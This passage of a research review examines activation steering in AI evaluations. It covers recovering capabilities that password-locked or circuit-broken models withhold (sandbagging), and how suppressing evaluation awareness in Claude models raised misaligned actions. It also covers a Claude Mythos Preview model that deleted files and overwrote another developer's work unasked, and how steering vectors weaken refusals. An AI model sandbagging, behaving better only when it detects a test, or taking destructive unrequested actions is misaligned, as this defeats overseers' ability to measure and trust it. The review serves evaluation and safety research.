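| Llama 3.2 1B, straight | 21 | 16 | 14 | 15 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, curved | 17 | 47 | 24 | 28 |
| Phi-3.5 mini, straight | 2.1 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| Phi-3.5 mini, curved | 93.4 | 14.9 | 25.4 | 6.7 |

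(The figures are the largest increases in the probability of the target answer, in percentage points.)

In free text, straight steering had the larger maximum effect in four of eight comparisons, curved steering had the larger effect in three, and one was a tie. For rudeness in Llama, the straight vector raised the trait score by 86 points, while the curved path raised it by 26. The comparisons did not match the two methods for coherence, and both models are small. The straight vectors for Phi also had almost no effect on any of the four forced-choice behaviours, possibly because the vectors were poor or the layer did not suit them.

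Curvature could also explain low directional agreement. When Raval and colleagues sorted the negative examples of corrigibility into clusters and built a vector for each, the vectors differed considerably from the overall one. An average of several real directions can be weak even if each direction works for its own prompts. Split-half agreement helps distinguish this case from noise, because noise lowers it, whereas a stable mixture of directions gives high split-half agreement but low agreement between individual pairs. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* lists, among the common improvements, filters that discard inconsistent pairs before averaging. If the pairs contain such a mixture, these filters could remove a real part of the behaviour.

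Raval and colleagues used 8,000 to 10,000 example conversations per attribute to build their curved paths, which makes curved steering hard to use on a dormant behaviour. An evaluator with a few hundred pairs could instead cluster them and test one straight vector per cluster, as long as each cluster is large enough to pass the split-half check.

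## Can steering bring out a capability that a model withholds?

Steering failed to recover withheld capabilities in an early and influential test. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues deliberately hid capabilities in language models through password-locking and circuit-breaking, then compared ways of recovering them on multiple-choice questions and code generation. According to Le and colleagues' summary, prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden capabilities but adding a steering vector could not, and only fine-tuning worked on code. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning wherever possible.

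Later papers differ on how far the failure extends. Le and colleagues describe it as a failure of additive steering in general, but both *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* and Tan, Le and Williams-King mention it only for circuit-broken models. Circuit breaking is meant to make a model harder to unlock, so failure on a model with only a password lock would be more surprising.

Fine-tuning is a strong baseline for steering. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, training on one correct demonstration of a task fully restored performance on that task in two locked versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Steering would still be useful if it matched this result, because it leaves the weights unchanged and helps locate the lock within the network.

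### The reference graft and its threshold

In August 2026, Le and colleagues challenged the negative verdict with the reference graft, which overwrites the coordinate with its honest value:

$$h \;\leftarrow\; h - (h^{\top}v)\,v + t^{*}v$$

Here $v$ is the unit vector from the average locked activation to the average honest one, and $t^{*}$ is the average coordinate of the honest activations along $v$. The rest of the activation stays unchanged.

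The researchers measured $v$ and $t^{*}$ from about 40 pairs of honest and locked activations. They then added layers one at a time, up to five, each time choosing the layer that brought the model's answer probabilities closest to its honest ones. They applied the graft at every token.

A sweep from the locked value ($m$ = 0) to the honest value ($m$ = 1) in a password-locked Qwen2.5 1.5B tested how far the coordinate has to move to raise accuracy. Accuracy stayed low at first, reached half of its total rise at $m$ = 0.61, and levelled off near the honest value. It went from 10% to 90% of the rise within a range of 0.32, whereas a linear rise would have taken 0.80.

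This model's locked and honest states, at −28 and +68, are 96 apart, so accuracy is halfway up at a coordinate of

$$-28 + 0.61 \times 96 \approx 31$$

Setting the coordinate to zero is a common way to remove a direction's influence, but here it covers only 0.29 of the distance and leaves the model locked. An evaluator who tried several small pushes, up to $m$ = 0.3, would see little change and might conclude that the direction was unrelated to the lock.

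Part of the sudden change in accuracy may come from the scoring. A multiple-choice answer counts as correct only when the correct letter is the most probable, so accuracy can change suddenly even when the probabilities change gradually.

Setting the coordinate to zero works much better when a prompt causes the sandbagging, because the coordinate is then close to zero when the model answers honestly. Removing the direction in this way at one to three layers recovered 85% to 102% of the gap in Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, but only 24% in Llama 2 7B.

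### Recovery on eleven locked models

Le and colleagues compared the graft with fine-tuning and with setting the coordinate to zero on eleven password-locked models. The figures are the average share of the gap recovered on new science questions, with three to six runs per model:

| Model | Graft | Fine-tuning | Coordinate set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 98% | 102% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 98% | 101% | 97% |
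| Qwen2.5 14B | 98% | 100% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 94% | 100% | 6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 101% | 101% | 77% |
| Qwen3 8B | 99% | 103% | 90% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 101% | 99% | 96% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96% | 92% | 68% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 98% | 90% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99% | 102% | 74% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 101% |

The graft recovered 94% to 101% in every model. Random directions recovered at most 1%, and random noise at most 3%, so an arbitrary disturbance to the model would not produce this result. The main scores use the probabilities of the answer letters, but recovery was similar (93% to 101%) when four of the models generated their answers freely.

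Setting the coordinate to zero gave erratic results, with a standard deviation of 43 points in Qwen2.5 14B. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the average recovery was 34%, but random guessing alone could give up to 31%, because the gap between locked and honest accuracy was 0.80.

The graft also worked on password-locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues released. It recovered 99% of the gap in Mistral 7B Instruct and 94% in the base Mistral 7B, but only 44% in Gemma 2 9B. This is the most direct evidence against a general claim that steering cannot open password locks, because Le and colleagues did not make these locks themselves.

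### Code, reinforcement learning and circuit breaking

For code generation, Le and colleagues trained models to write correct Python solutions when given the password and to imitate a much weaker model without it, then tested the programs by running them against test cases. The graft recovered 99% of the gap in Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, 92% in the 7B version and 105% in CodeLlama 7B. In Qwen3 4B, a general-purpose model, it recovered only 39% and lowered the score with the password by 22 percentage points.

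These code locks may be easier to open than those in *The Elicitation Game*. Setting the coordinate to zero was enough to recover over 90% in two of the four models. Le and colleagues did not test the graft on the original code locks.

The graft also worked on models that had learned through reinforcement learning to withhold a single answer letter. It recovered 99% of the capability in Qwen2.5 1.5B, 101% in Qwen3 4B and 95% in Llama 3.2 3B. In a variant that learned while generating free text, the suppression was spread over many tokens, and in three of the four usable runs no graft recovered the capability while keeping the text fluent. This is a serious limit because most dangerous capabilities involve more than choosing a letter.

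Circuit breaking defeated the graft entirely. In circuit-broken models that Le and colleagues built themselves, recovery was −11%, meaning that accuracy fell below its locked level. Fine-tuning recovered at most 19%, so these models seem harder to unlock than those of Hofstätter and colleagues, where fine-tuning worked. The capability was still there, since accuracy with the password stayed within 0.04 of the original model's. (On the circuit-broken model that Hofstätter and colleagues released, forced-choice scores suggested success while the generated text was largely incoherent.)

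More complicated fixed edits did no better. Le and colleagues fitted a map from locked activations to honest ones that reproduced the honest coordinate almost exactly but recovered none of the withheld capability. They think later layers reroute the activation again after every edit, so matching the honest state at the edited layers is not enough.

Tan, Le and Williams-King got around this by running each model once on the password, saving the keys and values that its attention layers stored for those tokens, and inserting them into the same layers in runs without the password. This restored the full capability in both the password-locked and the circuit-broken versions of three models.

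The method is closer to prompting than to steering, because inserting the stored values is mathematically equivalent to typing the same text into the prompt. The real password was a word and four digits between vertical bars, but a different word and number in the same format worked just as well. Leaving out the bars lowered recovery to between 0.6 and 0.7. An auditor who guessed only the format could therefore have unlocked even the circuit-broken models with an ordinary prompt.

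### Operation, dose or layer?

Le and colleagues blame the earlier failure mainly on the operation. Adding a vector, they argue, neither sets the coordinate nor reaches the honest value. But whether the push reaches the honest value is a matter of dose, and a raw mean-difference vector already has the right length:

$$\bar{h}_{\text{locked}} + 1 \cdot \left(\bar{h}_{\text{honest}} - \bar{h}_{\text{locked}}\right) = \bar{h}_{\text{honest}}$$

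At α = 1, ordinary CAA moves the average locked activation exactly to the honest average, at the layer and token position where the evaluator measured it. In the Qwen example, it adds 96 to every question's coordinate. A question that started at −45 instead of −28 would end at 51, above the halfway point of 31. Only questions that started below −65 would end below that point.

An evaluator could easily miss this because of the coefficient's scale. If they first rescale the vector to length 1, it takes a coefficient of about 59 to reach the halfway point and 96 to reach the honest value. A sweep from −2 to 2 would then cover only 2% of the distance to the honest value, while the same sweep with the raw vector would go past it.

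Addition and grafting give different results when the evaluator edits several layers. Suppose two layers share the same axis and nothing between them changes the coordinate. Adding the raw vector at both layers moves the coordinate from −28 to 68 and then to 164. With grafting, the first edit sets the coordinate to 68 and the second leaves it there, because it writes the same value again. Addition can also overshoot on tokens already near the honest value.

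The choice of which tokens to steer is another possible cause. Le and colleagues edit the activations at every token, including those in the question. CAA usually starts after the prompt, which may be too late if the model computes its one-letter answer while processing the question.

The evidence that the layer matters is more direct. Le and colleagues kept the directions and the honest values fixed and changed only which five layers they grafted:

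| Password-locked model | Selected layers | Random layers | Worst layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 74% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99% | 82% | 0% |

A graft at the wrong layers can therefore fail as badly as additive steering did. This fits the layer window Tan, Le and Williams-King proposed.

So changing either the strength or the layer can turn success into failure, even when the operation stays the same. None of these experiments changes only the operation, because Le and colleagues did not include additive steering among their baselines. For plain password locks, an unsuitable strength, layer or token position seems a more likely cause of failure than addition itself. A fair test would add the raw vector at the same layers and tokens as a successful graft, with coefficients from about 0.25 to 1.5, starting with one layer at a time so that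 the additions don't accumulate across layers.

### A graft without honest activations

Steering can also fail because the direction is wrong, even when that direction comes from the model's own honest activations. *Activation Flow* (ActFlow) builds a different direction using only correct answers, for evaluators who have an answer key but no password.

The method starts with the locked model's logits for a set of labelled questions. For each question, it raises the logit of the correct answer to 5 above the highest wrong one and leaves the rest alone. If the logits for A to D are 2, 9, 4 and 3 and the answer is A, the target is 14, 9, 4 and 3. It then looks for one vector $x$ that, when added to the activations of all the questions at one layer, moves their logits toward the targets. It does this in small steps that satisfy

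$$J(x)\,\dot{x} = \dot{\gamma}$$

where $\dot{\gamma}$ is the desired change in the logits, $\dot{x}$ is the change in the vector, and $J(x)$ describes how sensitive the logits are to it. Finally, it uses the shifted activations in place of honest ones to build a reference graft.

Forty questions with four options each give 160 equations for the 3,584 numbers in a Qwen2.5 7B vector, so many different vectors would reach the targets. The shortest steps reach them almost exactly but overfit the labelled questions. On average over six locked models, accuracy was 0.92 on the labelled questions and only 0.61 on new ones. ActFlow₅ works better and uses only the five directions to which the logits are most sensitive. It misses the exact targets but scored 0.84 on the labelled questions and 0.85 on new ones.

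That average of 0.85 compares with 0.05 for the locked models, 0.88 for fine-tuning on the same 40 answers and 0.92 for the honest models. ActFlow₅ did worst on Mistral 7B with a sandbagging prompt, where it reached 0.69 and fine-tuning reached 0.88.

Using labels can also introduce artefacts. When the researchers built a vector from a single question, one locked model gave that question's answer letter on 65 of 100 new questions. The vector had mostly made the model favour that letter. Fitting one vector to many questions with different answer letters avoids this.

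The ActFlow directions were nearly perpendicular to the honest ones, with a median absolute cosine similarity of 0.05. On two locks, one in Mistral and one in Qwen, the honest graft had an accuracy of at most 0.03 at every layer, while ActFlow₅ reached 0.72 and 0.82. An evaluator who swept every layer with only the honest direction would have wrongly reported that a single-layer graft could not open these locks.

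### Evaluation awareness in Llama 3.3 70B

An evaluator might instead try to stop a model from recognising that it is being tested. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, tried this with Llama 3.3 70B. A system prompt told the model that it was being tested on dangerous knowledge, would be shut down if it did too well, and should get as many answers wrong as possible. On 1,000 WMDP questions, its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%.

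They built evaluation-awareness directions from contrasting answers, such as "yes" and "no" to the question of whether the model was undergoing an evaluation. They also tried 15 SAE features, five related to testing or deception, five to accuracy or expertise, and five unrelated ones as controls. For comparison, they added a few sentences to the prompt saying that the model was now deployed and need not worry about being shut down. The table converts the reported recovery back into accuracy:

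| Intervention | Share of gap recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation-awareness directions | Under 5% | Under 18% |
| Unrelated feature for Japanese emoticons | 21.8% | 25.0% |
| Best SAE feature | 25% | About 26% |
| Sentences about deployment | 83% | About 51% |

WMDP questions have four options, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy. The best feature barely exceeded that, and the emoticon feature matched it. One would expect both results if steering had disrupted the instruction to answer wrongly without recovering any knowledge. Nguyen and colleagues could not rule out that the features had merely introduced "more targeted noise", and the comparison with chance makes this explanation more likely.

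The content of the features seemed to matter somewhat, since those related to deception, testing or multiple-choice answering took most of the top places. Separating the questions the model answers correctly under an honest prompt from those it gets wrong could help show whether steering recovers knowledge or only causes guessing. Recovered knowledge should raise accuracy mainly on the first group, whereas guessing would give about 25% on both.

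The failure of the evaluation-awareness directions has at least two possible explanations. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the model does not use these representations when it sandbags on WMDP, which is plausible because the prompt told it directly to answer wrongly. The steering may also have been too weak. The researchers normalised the directions and added them at strengths of ±0.5 and ±1. If the vectors had length 1, these additions were probably tiny compared with the residual stream. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether stronger steering would work.

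### Noise instead of a direction

Noise injection doesn't require choosing a direction. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) added increasing amounts of random noise to a model's weights and measured accuracy at each level. They reasoned that noise should only harm a model that is already doing its best, but may disrupt sandbagging before it destroys the capability being withheld.

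When a password-locked DeepSeek Math 7B was tested on school mathematics without the password, its best accuracy under noise was 5.0 times its accuracy without noise. With the password, the ratio was 1.0. For a locked Mistral 7B on WMDP, the ratio was 3.1 without the password and 1.01 with it. Noise also improved the accuracy of models that followed a prompt to sandbag, in every model and benchmark combination tested.

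The ratio does not measure how much of the gap closed. A locked model that goes from 5% to 25% on four-option questions has a ratio of 5, but random guessing would also score 25%. The problem of guessing does not apply to the mathematics problems, where the model has to produce a number. Taking the best of many noisy models also inflates the ratio, although the versions with the password went through the same selection and hardly improved.

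Later results on locks were much weaker. Noise recovered at most 3% of the gap on Le and colleagues' eleven models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* tested noise on two locked versions of Llama 3.3 70B and found an average ratio of 1.09 on tasks where the models sandbagged and 1.04 on tasks where they performed well. Such a small difference would be hard to use in an audit. The results may differ because some locks are more fragile than others. The number of attempts could matter too, since Tice and colleagues found that the best accuracy kept rising as they tried more random draws, up to 100.

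Noise is still a sensible check when an evaluator has no honest examples or answer key to train on, though scoring the result requires some way to recognise a correct answer. A null result is only weak evidence that the model isn't withholding a capability, because noise strong enough to stop the withholding may also damage the capability.

### Sandbagging that nobody installed

The closest example here to natural sandbagging is an experiment by Tice and colleagues with Mistral Large. The system prompt asked the model to do its best on a set of mathematics problems. The model then read a note in a file saying that developers would remove its knowledge of arithmetic if it scored above 5%. Nobody told it to answer wrongly, but its accuracy fell to 66.6% on 30 problems, while two versions of the model with added noise solved all 30.

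When the original model answered wrongly, its written reasoning included remarks about staying below the threshold. The reasoning of the two noisy versions did not mention the incentive. The noise may therefore have worked by making the model overlook the note, which differs from unlocking a trained rule. The behaviour was also fragile, since removing a phrase about the answers being monitored from the system prompt restored full performance.

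Training gives a password-locked model a fixed rule for when to fail, but, as *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* points out, a model that sandbags for its own reasons may have to work out when and how to do so. That could make the sandbagging easier to catch, if the reasoning is visible or leaves a clear trace in the activations, or make the capability harder to unlock, if the model adapts to attempts at elicitation. Experiments on password-locked models can't show which is more likely.

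They also don't show whether natural sandbagging would lie along one direction that a fixed edit can reverse. Reference grafts depend on this, and they fail on circuit-broken models and on most runs of the free-text variant. The grafts also need honest activations from the same mechanism, since directions transfer poorly between different ways of installing sandbagging. ActFlow needs only correct answers, but its tests so far cover multiple-choice questions and models that researchers had locked or told to sandbag.

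A model that withholds only one capability poses a further problem. One of the locked Llama models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* sandbagged only on hacking challenges. Training it on a different set of reasoning tasks raised its score on those tasks by 7% but did not improve its hacking. By contrast, a second model, which sandbagged broadly, improved on most tasks after training on one. A graft built from a harmless subject would probably also fail on the model that withheld only hacking.

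A steering test can therefore show that a model has a capability, but not that it lacks one. If a fixed steering intervention makes the model answer new questions well above chance, the model has the capability, however the sandbagging arose. A failed intervention may mean that the model lacks the capability, or that the evaluator used the wrong direction, layer or strength.

The Mistral Large setting would allow a better test than another password lock, because nobody had trained or instructed that model to sandbag. Tice and colleagues also wrote a control version of the note, in which a low score led to the bad consequences, and the model performed well with that note. Activations recorded with the control note could supply the honest average for a graft, and activations recorded with the original note could supply the locked average.

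## Does steering reveal harmful tendencies or create them?

Steering gives stronger evidence of knowledge than of harmful tendencies. If a steered model answers 60 of 100 new four-option questions correctly, it must have had the knowledge, since guessing would reach that score less than once in a billion attempts. No similar argument works for a harmful tendency. The training data of most models contains countless threats, lies and villains' speeches, and strong steering in the right direction can make almost any model sound hostile. A hostile output therefore shows that the model can write such text, but not that it would do so without the vector.

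### Three readings of a steered misdeed

Suppose steering makes a model blackmail an executive in a test. The model may have a tendency to blackmail, which some ordinary input could also trigger. It may instead be portraying misconduct, as it would if a user asked it to write a villain's part in a story. Or the blackmail may be a steering-induced artefact, which comes from the vector alone and reflects nothing the unsteered model would do. Each reading leads to different expectations:

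| Reading | At low strength | At high strength |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency | Misconduct rises in situations that offer a motive or an opportunity, and stays rare elsewhere | It becomes common in those situations, until the text breaks or another behaviour takes over |
| Portrayal | The tone or role changes first, whatever the situation | Misconduct becomes exaggerated and appears even in reply to harmless questions |
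| Artefact | Little or no misconduct | Misconduct appears together with errors, lost refusals or broken text, and unrelated vectors can have the same effect |

These are rough expectations, and a real case can fit more than one. Portrayal can also cause harm, since a model that plays a villain while it has access to real files can still delete them.

The strength needed to bring out the behaviour is also informative. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, each unit of strength raises the log-odds of a behaviour by a fixed amount $a$. A behaviour with an unsteered rate of $p_0$ therefore reaches 50% at a strength of

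$$m = \frac{1}{a}\,\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$$

With $a$ = 2, a behaviour that occurs in 1% of cases without steering reaches 50% at a strength of 2.3, while one that occurs once in a million cases needs a strength of 6.9. If the text breaks down at a strength of 5, the rarer behaviour never gets above about 2%. These comparisons only work for a single vector, because one built from examples of blackmail probably has a much larger $a$ than one built from examples of impatience. An evaluator can apply the same vector in several situations, or to two versions of a model, and see where the misconduct appears at the lowest strength.

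### Steering against prompting on 50 behaviours

Traits that sound misaligned are among the easiest for steering to produce. For each of 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak built a vector from five prompts that ask for the behaviour and five that ask for its opposite or for neutral behaviour, each combined with 20 questions. They added the vector at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B and compared the results with a simple prompt that told the same model which persona to adopt. A judge model scored how strongly each answer showed the trait, from 0 to 100:

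| Category | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception and power-seeking | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering adjusts dispositions inside the model but struggles to inject knowledge. The poor quality of the steered text could also explain their results. Steered answers had an average coherence of 49, compared with about 88 for prompting, and an average relevance of 44, compared with 79 and 82 for the two prompted models, one of which was a version of GPT-4. Imitating Marie Curie takes correct details about her life and work, which a confused answer lacks. But a confused answer can easily be mistaken for a hallucination, and steering toward hallucination beat prompting by more than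 60 points, one of the largest gains in the study. The coherence and relevance averages cover all trials, so answers at the best steering strengths may have been clearer.

A short instruction was enough to bring Llama's misalignment score to 69, so the model can portray misaligned traits on request. The steering vectors came from prompts that asked for the same traits, so the steering score of 71 may reflect the same ability. It is weak evidence that Llama would deceive anyone without being prompted or steered to do so.

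### Broad misconduct from insecure code

Cao and colleagues built their vectors without prompts that ask for misconduct. They were studying emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of unsafe examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. Earlier results were mixed on whether steering can have the same effect.

They fine-tuned a copy of each model on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. They then removed the code, ran the requests alone through the original model and the fine-tuned copy, and averaged the difference between their activations:

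$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|T_i|}\sum_{t\in T_i}\left(h_{\ell,t}^{\text{fine-tuned}}(x_i) - h_{\ell,t}^{\text{original}}(x_i)\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is a request, $T_i$ is the set of its token positions and $\ell$ is the layer. Averaging within each request first keeps long requests from dominating the vector. In the main experiments, Cao and colleagues added three times this vector at two to four layers of the original model while it processed the prompt and for the next three steps of its answer. The model then continued without steering, although it could still use the steered activations of the earlier tokens.

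They tested six models on StrongREJECT and on HEx-PHI, a set of 300 harmful requests in ten categories. The figures are the percentages of answers that were both harmful and coherent:

| Model | StrongREJECT, fine-tuned | StrongREJECT, steered | HEx-PHI, fine-tuned | HEx-PHI, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 11.5 | 18.2 | 21.7 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 13.4 | 19.8 | 26.3 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 19.8 | 23.3 | 28.7 | 35.3 |
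| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 21.7 | 57.5 | 32.7 | 62.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 11.2 | 6.7 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.6 | 20.5 | 8.0 | 34.0 |

Without steering or fine-tuning, no model exceeded 2.9% on StrongREJECT or 4.3% on HEx-PHI. In Qwen3.5 27B, steering produced misconduct in all 16 categories of the two benchmarks, including disinformation, malware and financial advice. Vectors from copies trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports also raised the model's rates.

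The exact rates are less certain than the overall pattern. In a separate comparison of layer groups in Qwen3.5 27B, Cao and colleagues found that the same four layers and coefficient gave 33.6% on StrongREJECT instead of 23.3%. Steering only the last two of those layers gave 0.3%. They take this as a sign that later layers do not induce misalignment, but steering two layers instead of four also reduces the total amount of steering.

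Steering produced more misconduct than fine-tuning in every comparison, which Cao and colleagues take as a sign that steering is the greater risk. Steering strength may explain part of the gap. At a coefficient of 1, the vector moves the original model's average activation on the coding requests to the fine-tuned model's average, so a coefficient of 3 goes well past that average at the steered layers. In their separate strength sweep over the first 16 layers, a coefficient of 1 produced almost no harmful answers.

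Their main control was a vector built the same way from a copy trained on secure code. It produced no harmful answers on either benchmark, and all but one of the 613 answers were coherent. So the effect depends on what the fine-tuning taught, not only on how the vector was built. One weakness of this control is that the researchers did not rescale the vectors to a common length. If training on secure code changed the activations less, the control vector also steered the model less strongly. The secure-code copy itself gave harmful answers to 9.9% of StrongREJECT requests and 15.0% of HEx-PHI requests, so a vector that produces no harmful answers does not show that the fine-tuned model is safe.

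Steering mainly reveals that the models are able to write harmful answers. Cao and colleagues used one vector for hundreds of different requests, so the details of the harmful answers must have come from the model. But every prompt in the two benchmarks is a harmful request, so a harmful answer means that the model stopped refusing. Cao and colleagues point out that models with emergent misalignment can still refuse direct harmful requests while giving misaligned answers to open-ended questions. Their results therefore do not show that the steered models would cause harm when nobody asks for it.

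### Weakened refusals and other off-target changes

Steering can weaken refusals even when the vector has no obvious connection to harm. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models with CAA vectors for traits such as openness, hallucination and self-awareness, using coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5, and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests from JailbreakBench. Some prompts contained only the request, while others added a simple jailbreak that either forbade apologies and disclaimers or made the model begin its answer with a set sentence.

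Without a jailbreak, steering usually changed the compliance rate by less than 15 percentage points. With a jailbreak, the changes often exceeded 30 points. Across the whole study, they ranged from a 50-point fall to a 57-point rise. In Qwen2.5 14B, steering toward self-awareness raised compliance from 4% to 42% without a jailbreak, and to 80% with one. An evaluator could easily mistake this increase for a link between self-awareness and malice.

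A trait's meaning poorly predicted how steering toward it would affect compliance. Steering toward sycophancy generally made models comply more, as one might expect, but steering toward either coordination with other AI systems or opposition to LGBTQ rights made them comply less.

Li and colleagues found that a vector's similarity to the refusal direction was a better predictor of its effect on compliance. The refusal direction is the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. Compliance rose with vectors that pointed away from this direction and fell with vectors that pointed along it. In five of the six models, the correlation between cosine similarity and the effect on compliance with one of the jailbreaks was between −0.92 and −0.95. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B, showed no such relationship.

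To test whether this overlap causes the effect, they removed it from each steering vector before steering:

$$v^{\perp} = v - (v^{\top}\hat{r})\,\hat{r}$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. The average size of the changes in compliance fell by about 15% to 25% in the five larger models, whereas the changes should have disappeared if the overlap were the whole cause. In Qwen2.5 14B, the average change under the jailbreak with the set opening sentence fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points.

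Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on several directions, or that later layers rebuild the component they removed. Random variation may also contribute where the changes were small to begin with, since an average change of two or three points is hard to measure with about 100 requests. Random variation cannot explain the result for Qwen2.5 14B, however. So similarity to the refusal direction works well as a warning sign, but removing the overlap does not make a vector safe to use in an audit.

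Cao and colleagues cite earlier research in which even random vectors weakened refusals. A rise in compliance with harmful requests is therefore poor evidence of a harmful tendency, whatever the vector was meant to do. Harmless requests that models sometimes refuse by mistake provide a useful check. In Li and colleagues' Qwen models, the self-awareness vector also reduced mistaken refusals, which suggests it made the models more compliant in general. The vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights sharply increased mistaken refusals.

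Other behaviours also affect one another when steered, but the similarity between their vectors predicts these effects much less well. Raj's comparison of seven depths at η = 0.20 produced 1,176 measurements of how steering one behaviour changed another. The rank correlation between the cosine similarity of the two behaviours' vectors and the change in the second behaviour was 0.29, ranging from 0.21 to 0.37 in individual models.

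When Raj ignored the signs and compared only sizes, the correlation fell to 0.04. Similarity can therefore help predict whether another behaviour will rise or fall, but it is almost no help in predicting by how much. Steering with one vector can affect the behaviour associated with another even when the two are nearly perpendicular, probably because later layers combine the directions in ways that a cosine at one layer cannot measure.

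These changes peak near 42% of the way through the models, within or close to the range of layers that Raj chose for Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. The layers that suit steering best can therefore also have the most side effects. An evaluator who steers toward one trait and finds another may be seeing such a side effect.

### Suppressing evaluation awareness

Steering gives better evidence of a harmful tendency when the vector changes how the model interprets its situation without directly promoting misconduct. Experiments on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, take this approach. If a model behaves well partly because it recognises a test, suppressing that recognition should have a similar effect to making the scenario more realistic.

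Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes such an experiment with 100 honeypot prompts, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in over 80% of cases and never took a misaligned action. The researchers then steered against several SAE features, including one for "fake or suspicious content", and against four vectors derived from pairs of contrasting statements. In one pair, the first statement described the assistant as undergoing testing and the second described it as having a conversation with a user.

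| Condition | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, unsteered | 0% |
| Steered against evaluation awareness, most vectors | 0%, or 1–5% |
| Steered against evaluation awareness, highest rate | 8–9% |
| Steered along ten random SAE features | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered | About 11% |

Picking the highest rate from several vectors does not explain the result, because a vector with a true rate of 1% would produce eight or more misaligned actions in 100 prompts only about once in 100,000 tries. The random features make a general disturbance a less likely cause, but their length was matched only to that of the other SAE features. Anthropic left the vectors from contrasting statements at their original relative lengths, so some of them may have pushed the model harder than the random ones did. The researchers also tuned the strengths by hand to get the largest visible effect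 without much damage, and excluded garbled transcripts.

One steered transcript fits two of the readings. In it, the model works for a company whose files show that it has been leaking secrets, and a maintenance window gives it a chance to delete them without leaving a record. Unsteered, the model emphatically refused to delete them. When the researchers steered against the contrast between testing and conversation, it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files without reasoning about the deletion. Anthropic notes that this lack of reasoning is unusual for natural misconduct. Steering may have led the model to take every available action without weighing it, or may have damaged its reasoning, which would make the deletion an artefact.

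The effect also varied between tests. On 50 prompts about sabotaging research, misaligned actions rose from zero to a few percent, compared with over 40% for the unsteered Claude Sonnet 4. On a test of financial crime, they stayed at zero. In longer simulated conversations, steering against some of the vectors led to more concerning behaviour than steering with random features did. Most of this behaviour was going along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios rather than pursuing harmful goals unprompted. Weakened refusals could explain some of this behaviour.

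Two further results suggest that the tendency is real but limited. An earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved slightly even without steering, and suppressing evaluation awareness increased its misconduct more than that of the final version. We would expect this if steering reveals a tendency, since a behaviour that already occurs occasionally takes less steering to elicit. Anthropic also studied 1,000 unsteered responses from the earlier version and found that, among those that did not mention a test, how active the evaluation-awareness features were weakly predicted which responses were misaligned. The features therefore seem to matter without steering too, although they explain little of the variation.

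Anthropic also considered whether the vectors represented ethics as well as testing, in which case steering against them would directly make the model less ethical. This is less likely because the contrasting statements do not mention good or bad behaviour, but it is still possible. Overall, Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depends partly on evaluation awareness.

Later models gave weaker results. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reports that suppressing evaluation awareness with some vectors slightly increased blackmail, while steering with random vectors did not. Suppression did not change the results on tests of sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. On tests of deception and sycophancy, several vectors made the model behave worse, but others made it behave better, and random vectors sometimes shifted the scores as much. Anthropic therefore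 considered a severe effect unlikely. Without the random vectors for comparison, the worse scores could have looked like hidden tendencies. Steering against evaluation awareness or refusal also made no significant difference on LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology knowledge, so it gave no sign of sandbagging there.

Compared with earlier models, Claude Sonnet 5, released in 2026, mentions being tested significantly more often, but Anthropic says this awareness has so far had "only modest behavioral effects". A model can recognise most tests and still behave much the same when it is not being tested.

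### Emotion vectors and a reversal at high strength

Steering results are easier to interpret when the model has already misbehaved without steering. In 2026, Anthropic investigated destructive actions that an earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview had taken during real programming work inside the company. The model had, for example, deleted files nobody asked it to delete and overwritten another developer's work. The researchers cut the transcripts off just before each destructive action, steered the model and had it continue. They already knew the tendency existed, so they were testing only what made it stronger or weaker.

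Surprisingly, vectors for positive emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed", made destructive actions more common. Vectors for frustration and paranoia made them less common, as did vectors for careful personas, such as "perfectionist" and "cautious". Anthropic's explanation is that positive emotions push the model to act at once, whereas negative emotions and careful personas lead it to stop and think about the risks. Consistent with this, the model deliberated less under the positive emotions and more under the others.

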